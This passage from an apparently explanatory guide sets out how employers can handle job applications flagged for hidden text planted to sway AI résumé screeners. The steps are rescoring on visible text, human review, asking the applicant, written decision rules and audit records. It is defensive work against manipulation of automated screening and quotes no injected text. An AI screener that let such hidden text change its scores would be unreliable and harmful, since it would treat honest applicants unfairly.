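2. **Make the shortlist from the new scores.** A flagged applicant who doesn't make it loses out for the same reason as everyone else, and nobody needs to accuse her of anything.
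3. **Have a person look at the flagged files that remain.** The reviewer compares the flagged passage with the page, without seeing the score. If the passage is a watermark, a header or decoration, the reviewer clears the flag before the recruiter sees it.
4. **Ask the applicant.** Send her the passage, ask how it got there, and give her several days to reply.
5. **Decide by a rule written in advance.** The employer might overlook a hidden list of skills that the applicant really has, treat a hidden false claim like any other lie, and reserve rejection for conduct that the applicant can't explain. A person makes the decision and writes down the reason.
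6. **Keep a record.** It should hold the original file, the flagged passage, both scores, the applicant's answer, the reviewer's name and the outcome.

Rescoring flagged files on their visible text before reviewing them saves a great deal of work. Suppose an employer shortlists 3% of the 62,029 applicants in the hireEZ comparison, and flagged applicants score about as well as others on their visible text. Only about 24 of the 793 flagged files would make the shortlist and need review, and about three of those would belong to honest applicants. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take four hours. Without rescoring, the employer would have to review all 793 files or wrongly reject about 110 honest applicants.

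The message to the applicant should be neutral, for example:

> Your file contains text that we can't see on the page, which we have copied below. Do you know how it got there? Some templates and converters add text by accident. Your application is still under consideration, and we scored it without this text.

Some applicants will lie in reply, and the employer usually can't prove it. These lies do little harm, because the hidden text no longer affects the score and the applicant reached the shortlist on the visible part of her application. An interviewer can test the claims she made there, as with any other candidate.

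The record protects the employer if someone challenges a decision, and it supplies the error rates that the hireEZ study lacks. Twice a year, someone other than the recruiters should count the flags that reviewers cleared, broken down by region, language and any other group for which the employer may lawfully hold data. The employer should store that data apart from the applications, where neither the screener nor the reviewer can see it. Since reviewers see only shortlisted files, the employer should add a random sample of the rest. If the same template keeps turning up among the cleared files, the employer can have the vendor adjust the detector to ignore it, so that later applicants don't have to explain why they used it.
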